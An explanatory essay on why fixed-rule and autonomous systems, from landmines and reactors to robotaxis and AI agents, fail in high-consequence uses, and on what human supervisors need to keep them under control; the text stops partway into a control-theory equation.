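# How simple and autonomous systems fail in high-consequence uses, and what human oversight can do about it

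## Simple, automated and autonomous systems, and the human's place in them

Machines that carry out tasks on their own range from devices with a single fixed rule to software that interprets its surroundings and chooses among many actions. A landmine is at the simple end. It explodes when anything presses on it hard enough, whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow. A driverless taxi is near the other end, because its software has to work out whether a shape in the road is a child or a plastic bag, and then brake, steer round it or carry on. Both machines can kill someone nobody meant to harm, but they fail in different ways and give people different chances to intervene. The same differences appear among aircraft, medical devices, trading systems and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction from their users.

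### From automatic to autonomous

Engineers and policy writers place machines on a rough scale of complexity, from automatic through automated to autonomous. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) calls a machine automatic if it has a very simple, mechanical response to its environment, as a toaster or a tripwire does. An automated machine, such as a programmable thermostat, follows more complex rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from the code, such as a robot that has taught itself to walk.

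The simplest systems can be described in one sentence. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. Such a device succeeds only where its sensors capture everything that matters, and weight does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A robot vacuum cleaner is slightly more complex. It keeps a map of the floor to track places its sensors cannot currently reach, but it still uses fixed rules to choose its actions. More complex systems compare possible actions against a goal.

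Experts disagree about where "automated" stops and "autonomous" starts. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a proposal from Andrew Williams that anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output, while an autonomous system works from a higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action. The autonomous system's overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be. Other experts consider autonomy just a more complicated form of automation. The labels are loose enough that a self-driving car could take either. Scharre and Horowitz classed self-driving cars as "automated", along with programmable thermostats, but a car that picks its own way through traffic fits Williams's description of an autonomous system fairly well.

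For questions of safety, a simpler division is more useful. A simple, or fixed-rule, system is one whose responses follow one or a few set rules that a trained user can state in full. A soldier who lays a mine can state its rules, but nobody can do this for a driverless taxi, including the people who built it. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a complex system may still behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but that no one can confirm how it will behave under all of them.

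### Complexity, task and control

The scale from automatic to autonomous measures only complexity. Scharre and Horowitz argue that people who talk about autonomy conflate three properties that vary independently: the machine's complexity, its task, and its relationship to a human controller. A thermostat in an empty house, for example, is fully autonomous in terms of human control because it works without supervision, yet it is about as simple as a machine can be. A mine and a toaster are both simple and both run without a person once started, and the mine is more dangerous only because of its task.

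| System | Complexity | Harm if the task goes wrong | Human control while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in an empty house | Low | Usually minor | None |
| Landmine | Low | Death or injury | None |
| AI agent that asks before each risky step | High | Depends on what it can reach | Approval |
| Self-driving car with an attentive driver at the wheel | High | Death or injury | Supervision |
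| Self-driving car with only passengers | High | Death or injury | None from the passengers |

The word "autonomous" therefore means little unless the task is specified. A person usually still chooses the destination of a car that drives itself from door to door. Boulanin and Verbruggen apply the term to individual functions rather than whole machines, because a weapon that navigates by itself raises far fewer concerns than one that selects its own targets. They also cite a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, which concluded that defining "levels" of autonomy was a waste of time and money.

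Levels of autonomy are still in use despite this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale on which a level-1 system can conduct a single automated task, a level-2 system a range of them, and a level-5 system all tasks without oversight or control. The scale therefore combines two different things in one number, the range of tasks a system can do and whether anyone supervises it. The survey also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is right under its own definition because a system must be able to do every task to qualify. As Scharre and Horowitz use the term, however, an agent that someone leaves to work overnight with no means of interrupting it is already fully autonomous for that job, even if the job is narrow.

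### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary for human control is based on a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Scharre distinguishes three positions a person can have relative to this loop.

With a human in the loop, the machine performs a step, then waits for approval before continuing. For example, a coding agent might ask its user for permission before deleting a file. With a human on the loop, the machine continues unless the person watching stops it, as when a car steers itself while a driver sits ready to take the wheel. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. The thermostat's owner, for example, finds out how it performed only after coming home.

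The human's position depends on how a device is set up and used. Scharre notes that a thermostat the owner can watch and adjust from a phone counts as supervised while the owner is watching. A change of habits or a lost connection can therefore move a system from one category to another even if its design stays the same.

People who build AI agents have adopted these terms, but sometimes use them more loosely. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), "out of the loop" describes an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance, whereas Scharre's condition is that nobody can intervene. The study examined a public collection of specifications for agents that work in repeated cycles. It found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated at actions that were destructive, financial, external or carried out on live systems. This figure is based on what people wrote in their specifications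 and does not measure how carefully anyone read the approval requests.

That gap is the main complaint of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons policy to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for further training. The user of an AI agent now has all three jobs, on top of the task the agent was supposed to help with. They stress that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to them. Scharre had attached a similar condition to the definition, that a person in the loop needs enough information to make a real decision rather than a pro forma one. Scharre writes that a steering wheel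 gives an inattentive driver, at highway speed in dense traffic, "merely the illusion of control". The three categories describe who is in a position to act, but not whether that person would act correctly and in time.

### What counts as a failure

By Scharre's definition, an autonomous system fails when it stops behaving as its human operator intended, whatever the reason. If people lay a mine to stop soldiers and mean farmers no harm, the mine fails when it explodes under a farmer, even though it followed its rule. This definition is wider than the everyday one, in which a machine fails when it breaks.

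*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out the standard vocabulary of computer engineering, defines failure in much the same way, as a departure from correct service. This can happen because the system doesn't meet its specification or because the specification didn't adequately describe what the system was for. The paper also distinguishes a failure from its causes. A fault, such as a mistake in a program, can lie dormant for years. When activated, it produces an error, meaning a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs only if that error reaches the system's outward behaviour. A system's failure modes are the forms its wrong behaviour takes, such as stopping entirely, acting too late, giving a wrong answer or raising a false alarm.

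The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how a system can fail even when every part works as specified. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the onboard software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. Nobody had accounted for how the legs would affect the software.

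Many engineers would say that nothing on the lander failed, because they use "failure" only for components that do not meet their requirements. Dulac and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe. Conversely, an operator who prevents an accident by ignoring the written procedure is, on their account, unreliable but safe.

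Defining failure by intention has its own drawbacks. It excludes cases where an operator wants something harmful and gets it, because a machine that carries out a bad order has not failed in this sense. It also assumes that the operator had a definite intention. Someone who lays a mine does, but someone who asks an AI agent to "tidy up" a shared folder may never have thought about most of the files in it. Whether a particular deletion was a failure may be settled only when somebody misses the file.

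How much a failure matters depends on what the system is doing and where. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison with it. Burning a slice of toast is a minor failure, while a taxi killing a pedestrian is a catastrophic one. A high-consequence use is one in which a single failure can be catastrophic. The term describes the use rather than the system, since the same self-driving car is, as Scharre observes, far less hazardous on a closed track than on a crowded street. The total harm also depends on how long the failure continues before someone corrects it, which is part of what Scharre calls damage potential.

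### Brittleness, fail-safes and shared causes

Some systems get gradually worse as conditions get harder, while brittle ones work well up to a limit and then collapse. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall in performance when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. Woods calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch and adapt when a surprise arrives, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event. Nuclear engineers use a related term, "cliff edge effect", which the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary describes as an abrupt shift into severely abnormal conditions after a small change in some input.

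In December 2025 a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic signals, and robotaxis from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Human drivers also have trouble at junctions when the signals are out, but they wave one another through.

Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff throughout an organisation notice trouble coming and quietly work around it. If so, an operator who replaces those staff with automation may discover the system's real limits only by exceeding them.

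In 2016, Scharre attributed the brittleness of machines to their inability to step outside their instructions and use common sense. That explanation fits a mine, but it fits a current AI agent much less well. Agents built on language models improvise, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers design them to be flexible across uses without step-by-step instructions. Because of this flexibility, nobody can list all their possible action sequences in advance. These agents can handle a wider range of situations than simpler machines, but the limits of that range are harder to find before a situation falls outside it.

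One response to brittleness is to control what happens when a system fails. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent, and fail-stop if it fails only by halting. Halting is mostly safe for a toaster or a factory robot, but a car that stops on an elevated road endangers the people inside it and everyone behind it. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan. Gioino reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Scharre also applies the term "fail-safe" to people, because a human supervisor often cannot prevent a failure but can keep it from continuing.

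The Wuhan stoppage also looks like a common-mode failure. *Common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia, defines this as two or more components or systems failing in the same manner because of a single event or cause. A hundred cars stopping together suggests a shared cause, but the police statement did not identify one. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation.

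Common-mode failures matter because they defeat backups. An airliner has several engines partly so that it can lose one, but this protection assumes that the engines won't all fail for the same reason. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly installed oil plugs. Identical copies of software carry identical flaws. Scharre contrasts this with people, who tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same one at the same moment. People do sometimes repeat one another's mistakes, as the L-1011 case shows, but that emergency required a separate omission at each engine, while a single faulty software update can put the same flaw in every system that receives it.

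### Kinds of evidence

There are six kinds of evidence on how these systems fail and what people can do about it, and none is sufficient alone. Theory can explain why accidents happen but rarely how often. Accident investigations reconstruct single events in great detail, but investigators see only the cases that ended badly, not the many in which the same flaw did no harm or an operator caught it. Experiments on people allow proper controls, but they use short tasks to stand in for months of uneventful watching. Tests of AI systems are limited to scenarios that someone has thought of. Records of everyday use cover millions of trips or flights but often lack a good comparison. Dulac and colleagues hold that a fair comparison requires accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. Trials of mechanisms that stop or limit a failing system show how well those mechanisms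 handle the failures that the testers chose to stage.

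## Theories of why simple and complex systems fail differently

### Known limits and wider range

Anyone who leaves a machine unattended relies on knowing beforehand where it will work and where it won't. Scharre treats this knowledge as one of two parts of effective control, alongside the ability to step in once the machine goes wrong. The knowledge is easy to get for a simple system. A mechanical thermostat follows one rule, so its owner can work out what will make it misread the room's temperature, such as a lamp on the shelf underneath. But the thermostat can't learn to correct for the lamp's heat, so the owner has to do all the adapting.

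A more capable machine takes over some of that adapting and becomes harder to predict as a result. Nobody can list in advance every place where a car crossing a city must stop, so its software has to work this out on the way, and the passenger has to trust the result. The sheer amount of software adds to the difficulty. Scharre reports an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave it with 2,000 to 10,000 errors. (These figures predate the use of AI to write and check code, and today's rates may differ.)

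Some software limits become apparent only under particular real-world conditions. Eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how it would affect the software. Systems that learn from examples can have limits that are even harder to anticipate. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment on image classifiers that generally recognised objects about as well as people did. The classifiers labelled patterns that looked like static to people as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A user who expected the classifiers to make the same mistakes as people would not have thought to test them on such patterns.

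Knowing a machine's limits helps only if the user can keep conditions within those limits. A lift can run on simple rules because its builders also control the shaft. Nobody has that kind of control over a city street, and a car with a few fixed rules would soon meet a situation the rules didn't cover.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that in some complex systems no amount of care will prevent every serious accident. His *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) was an early statement of the theory, and his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* later summarized it. The theory depends on two properties.

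Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem in the first can unexpectedly affect the second. On an assembly line the interactions are linear, and anyone can see how a breakdown affects the later steps. Coupling is tight when there is no slack, so steps cannot wait, their order cannot change and nobody can improvise a substitute.

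| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant, chemical plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university often produces surprises, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine out of sight and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident. He considers it "normal" because it follows from how the system is built, though it may be very rare.

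A landmine, like a dam, is simple and tightly coupled, since nothing comes between the pressure on it and the explosion. An AI agent with access to many tools has complex interactions, and its coupling depends on how people set it up. Somebody has time to catch a mistake if the agent submits its changes for review, but not if it can write directly to a live database. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that autonomous weapons would probably be both complex and tightly coupled. It warns of feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and may not know exist.

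### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant moved heat through two loops of water. The primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators, where water in a secondary loop boiled and drove the turbine.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the steam generators were no longer getting the water they needed to remove it.

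A backup supply should have taken over, but the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, reported that closed valves had put both backup lines out of service. According to Scharre, a repair tag for an unrelated system hid the indicator light for the closed valve, and the operators took eight minutes to discover the problem.

Meanwhile the pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group TMIA. A control room light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Scharre calls the light faulty. According to TMIA, it correctly showed whether the power was on, but it didn't show the valve's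 position.

No instrument showed whether water covered the core. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the primary loop's pressure, and that level was high even as coolant poured out through the stuck valve. To keep the emergency pumps from filling the pressurizer, the operators cut back the flow, as they had been trained to do. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because of the low pressure. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. The core overheated and over half of it melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. The NRC reports no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public.

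Perrow counts four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. In his view, the operators could easily have handled any one of the failures, but not the combination.

There is some evidence that people could have foreseen the combination. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points to the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977 and several similar failures and mistakes followed. An NRC inspector raised concerns about it and was told to keep to his own job. The Davis-Besse event did not include everything that went wrong in Pennsylvania, as a defender of Perrow could point out, but it did include the most damaging part, a stuck valve that operators didn't recognise. It happened eighteen months before the Pennsylvania accident, which a better system for passing on warnings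 might have prevented.

### How far the theory reaches

Perrow applies the theory more narrowly than many who borrow it. The entry says that the Challenger disaster, the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. Yet Scharre uses Challenger to illustrate normal accidents, and UNIDIR includes Chernobyl among its examples of why complex systems fail. Applied this loosely, the theory amounts to little more than a warning that complicated things sometimes go wrong. Perrow's stricter version covers only a small share of accidents, since he considers failures of single components vastly more frequent.

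Scharre also gives exposure as a reason to expect accidents. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter, a million encounters would produce about 100 such attacks. This arithmetic is sound, but it applies equally to simple and complex systems with the same failure rate.

The theory is also difficult to test against accident records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow puts airliners and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. They also argue that mining has always been dangerous, although Perrow puts it in a safer category. Chemical plants, which they cite as well, are not a counterexample, because Perrow puts them in his most dangerous category too. The mining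 example is also weaker than it looks, because Perrow expects mines to have many ordinary component failures.

Their better criticism is of how Perrow sorted the systems. Perrow admitted that his ratings for complexity and coupling might partly reflect which industries were already known to have system accidents. If so, the chart could not explain those accidents. Leveson and colleagues would rate individual designs instead of whole industries. Perrow's entry cites one attempt to measure complexity and coupling directly, Wolf and Berniker's study of chemical plants, and reports that it supports the theory.

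### Organisations that rarely fail

In Perrow's theory, a system with both tight coupling and complex interactions needs centralised and local control at once, and he saw no clear way to have both. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, because only people there can see the whole system. But when interactions are complex, operators need to make decisions on the spot, because only they can make sense of a strange local failure.

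Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick thought that some organisations had found a way to run hazardous operations for years with very few disasters. They called these high-reliability organisations. A recollection in *Organizing for Reliability* traces the interest to "groups in which the first error was the last trial", which therefore cannot learn by trial and error. The best-known examples are air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. As Leveson and colleagues summarise the research, people in such organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and defer to experience over seniority in a crisis. On a carrier, at least three people help set the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

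These organisations may not have faced the problem Perrow described, so their success may not answer him. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. If these systems are simple and loosely coupled, their good records support Perrow's theory.

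Leveson and colleagues also point out that the sailor only has the authority to abort a landing, which is almost always safe over open sea. Aborting may not be safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have nearly hit aircraft that they had no way of knowing were taking off from a crossing runway. A rule that lets anyone stop the machine works best where stopping is harmless, which it was not when robotaxis froze on Wuhan's elevated roads.

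The choice of cases is another weakness, because researchers who study only organisations with good records cannot tell whether others did the same things and still had accidents. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that nearly every hazardous organisation still in business would meet this test, and that accidents are fairly common in aircraft carrier landings compared with other high-risk activities.

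The best evidence for the approach is a US Navy programme called SUBSAFE, which began in 1963. Scharre cites testimony to Congress in 2003 that the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and had since lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. The difference is striking, but submarine design also changed over those decades. Safety also seldom competes with the navy's other goals here, because the programme has the narrow purpose of keeping water out and recovering if it gets in, and flooding is a disaster for the mission as well as the crew.

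Few developers of autonomous systems work in such conditions. La Porte and a colleague described people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and whose equipment changes slowly. A company that updates its driving software every few weeks can adopt these people's worry about failure and their habit of reporting near misses, but it cannot have decades of experience with the same machine.

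### Unsafe systems made of reliable parts

Leveson and colleagues think that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both overlooked the difference between reliability and safety. Perrow defined accidents in terms of failed parts, and the high-reliability researchers assumed that an organisation would be safe if every person and component did its job reliably. The difference can be large. For example, the calculated average time between failures for nuclear plants of Chernobyl's design is 10,000 years.

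Their central example is the Mars Polar Lander, which shut off its engines too early although no part had broken. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of an earlier paper by Leveson, adds that engineers already knew the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this signal, and the programmers followed the requirements. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded for a related reason, after engineers reused navigation software from the Ariane 4 without correcting errors in its specification and design.

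Duplicating a part guards against random breakage, because the spare will probably still work, but not against a mistaken requirement. A second computer running the same software would have shut off the lander's engines at the same moment. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards can even create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, according to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium fitted as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core.

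Dulac and colleagues accept this case against duplication but reject Perrow's pessimism, because engineers can instead remove the hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling or fit an interlock, a separate device that makes a dangerous state impossible. Connectors that fit together in only one way, for example, prevent wiring mistakes without adding anything for an operator to understand. Such designs usually reduce efficiency or performance, so the likelihood of an accident depends partly on how much of either people will give up. Ding, in *Machine Failing*, looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy software and how little say its users have in its design.

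Leveson's point also applies to simple systems, such as a landmine that kills a farmer, but anyone who reads the mine's rule can see what it leaves out. The lander's flaw was that one group's document left out something another group of engineers knew, and neither group could have found the flaw by checking its own work.

### Damage potential

These theories concern why systems fail. Scharre uses a separate concept, damage potential, for how much harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it or it stops. For a weapon, this depends on how hazardous each strike is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how large an area it can reach and how long it takes someone to intervene.

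Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. Suppose all four have the same sensor and targeting software, which sometimes mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar. Two of the weapons are real. The HARM is a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, while the Harpy circles over a wide area, looks for a radar and dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that can fire several missiles and return to base. Only one of the drones needs a person to approve each target.

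| Weapon | Who chooses the specific target | Time available to find a wrong target | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | Crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy | Weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One per launch |
| Drone with approval | Person, for each strike | Short, once its missile is in flight | One per approval |
| Drone without approval | Drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

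The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy has over thirty times as long to find a wrong one. Operators who notice the problem can stop launching Harpies, though they may be unable to recall those already in the air. The drone that attacks without approval combines a long search with several missiles, so it can repeat the same mistake until it has none left.

The number of wrong strikes is roughly the rate of attack multiplied by the time to correction, up to the limit of the ammunition on board. Suppose the unsupervised drone carries eight missiles and finds a false target every half hour. If someone stops it after one hour, it will have made two wrong strikes. If it is out of contact for six hours, it will find twelve false targets and hit eight before it runs out of missiles. Ten such drones, out of contact for as long, could make 80 wrong strikes.

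The comparison also shows that how much damage a system can do is separate from how complex it is. The Harpy's job is narrow and easy to describe, but the same flaw is more dangerous in it than in the HARM because the Harpy searches for longer and over a wider area.

Scharre reasons about designs, two of them imaginary, and assumes that the person giving approval will notice the problem. Approval limits the damage only if that person learns something between strikes. If a friendly radar looks just like an enemy one in the drone's picture, the person may approve strike after strike. In 2003 an operator of the US Patriot air-defence system accepted its mistaken identification of a British aircraft and authorised the shot that killed the crew.

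### One flaw in a thousand machines

Many machines can have the same flaw, as with the ten drones. Scharre argues that a military should add up the damage potential of every weapon of a given type operating at the same time.

A fleet of 1,000 units, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, averages 0.1 failures a day (1,000 × 1/10,000), whether the units fail separately or all together. In the first case, one unit fails about every 10 days, and in the second, all 1,000 fail on the same day about once every 27 years.

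| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any failure on a given day | About 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Typical bad day | One unit fails | All 1,000 fail |
| Failures expected over 10,000 days | 1,000, spread over about 950 days | 1,000, on a single day |

If the faults are independent, a unit fails about every ten days and the others keep working. Two or more fail on the same day about once in seven months, and the chance of ten failing together is too small to matter. If the fault is shared, the fleet runs without a failure for about 27 years on average, and then every unit fails at once.

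The second pattern is worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A tow truck can remove one stalled taxi, but a thousand stalled taxis can block a city's ambulances. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the two fleets do equal damage in the long run.

A shared fault is also much harder to detect in advance. A fleet with independent faults would have about 36 failures in its first year, so its operator would soon know the failure rate. With a shared fault, the fleet has a 96% chance of going a year without a failure and a 69% chance of going a decade. The operator could truthfully report 365,000 unit-days a year without a failure, but these amount to only 365 separate trials of the shared fault.

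Real fleets fall between the two extremes. If a tenth of each unit's risk came from a shared cause, the average number of failures would stay the same, but the whole fleet would fail together about once in 274 years. A shared flaw makes units fail together only if they also share a trigger, such as a date, a lost signal or a faulty update. The F-22s had both, since they ran the same software and crossed the date line together. A flaw that appears only when a car meets an unusual trailer will affect one car at a time, and the company may be able to fix the whole fleet after the first crash.

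### Do people make the same mistake together?

Scharre's contrast between identical software and varied people is plausible for slips and lapses. If 1,000 drivers each have a small chance of nodding off, they will not all do so in the same minute.

The argument is less convincing for mistakes that people learn. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water because their training told them to, and other crews with the same training and instruments might well have done the same. Operators at Davis-Besse had already made similar mistakes. Perrow also recounts a case, from Scott Snook's research, in which two US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. Having two fighters there did not prevent the error, even though the weather was clear and they had first flown past for a look.

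People protect one another from error when they know or can see different things. At Three Mile Island, the person who caught the error had not spent the previous two hours acting on the crew's assumptions. A thousand operators who learned from the same manual and watch identical screens offer one another less of this protection than their number suggests.

Scharre's contrast still holds as a matter of degree. Copies of the same software usually respond alike to the same input, and a company can change all of them overnight, whereas retraining a workforce takes months and never makes people identical. Two AI agents sold under different names may also run on the same underlying model, and buying both then gives less protection than the buyer might expect.

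Simple equipment can share faults too, usually because it shares a location, a maintenance crew or a design. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked both backup water lines. At Fukushima in 2011, Scharre notes, tsunami waves more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. The Challenger shuttle's booster joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. Leveson and colleagues explain that the first seal's failure led the second to fail, and that having a spare had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

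The largest shared fault in simple systems was probably the "Y2K" problem, in which computers and embedded chips around the world stored years in a form that could cause errors in 2000. Programmers repaired many of them in time. The rest failed in cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights, but Perrow reports that these failures stayed isolated because the systems were only loosely coupled to one another.

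## What a supervisor needs in order to control a system

### The ironies of automation

Organisations usually keep a person in charge of an automated system so that someone can take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes taking over harder, because it leaves the operator with a job that only someone in constant practice could do.

One argument is that a designer who considers operators slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to make up a sensible job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence crews, add that a scattered set of tasks makes it hard to form a mental model, an understanding of how the system turns inputs into outputs.

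Operators who only watch an automated system lose practice at controlling it. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine, an expert may handle the controls like a novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which someone who has to take over in a hurry cannot do.

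The operator is supposed to watch the automatic system, but Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some employers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, although engineers often praise systems that degrade gracefully.

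A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors in less time than a person can, nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, so Bainbridge's point is too strong as a general claim. A passenger who couldn't match the software's steering can still see that the car is heading for a ditch. Her point holds best where the supervisor can't see the right answer at the time, as when an operator must decide whether a dot on a radar screen is an enemy aircraft.

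Bainbridge suggests having operators control the system manually for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. Hawley and colleagues cite a related recommendation from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that designers should consider keeping people actively involved even where full automation would in theory perform better. This would make performance somewhat worse in normal operation but improve the chance of recovery when something goes wrong.

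### Supervisory control and the control loop

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called the operator's new role supervisory control. Hawley and colleagues recount that the idea came from spaceflight, where radio delays of minutes or hours prevented people on the ground from steering a distant craft. Sheridan proposed that people set the goals and an onboard computer handle each movement. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the results.

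Sheridan also set out ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the operator has stopped paying attention, the computer therefore waits at level 5 but acts at level 6.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) lists four requirements for control by a person or a machine. The controller needs a goal, a model of the process, feedback about the state of the process and a way to act on it, and all four went wrong at Three Mile Island.

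| Requirement | How it can fail | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | It conflicts with another goal or is a poor substitute for the real one | The crew had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling, but the core needed water |
| Model of the process | It is wrong or out of date | The crew believed that the relief valve had shut |
| Feedback | It is missing, late or misleading | A light showed whether the valve had power, not whether it was open |
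| Means of action | It is blocked, too weak or too slow | Closed valves cut off both backup water lines |

One of these failures can cause another. The misleading light gave the crew a wrong model, and more powerful controls would not have corrected it. A supervisor of an automated system has even more to understand, because the computer has its own goal, model and feedback, any of which may differ from the supervisor's.

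### What the controls can reach

Control theory provides an exact test for one of these requirements, the means of action. The engineer Rudolf Kalman developed it around 1960 for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Suppose that n numbers, such as temperatures or water levels, describe the state x of a system. The state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

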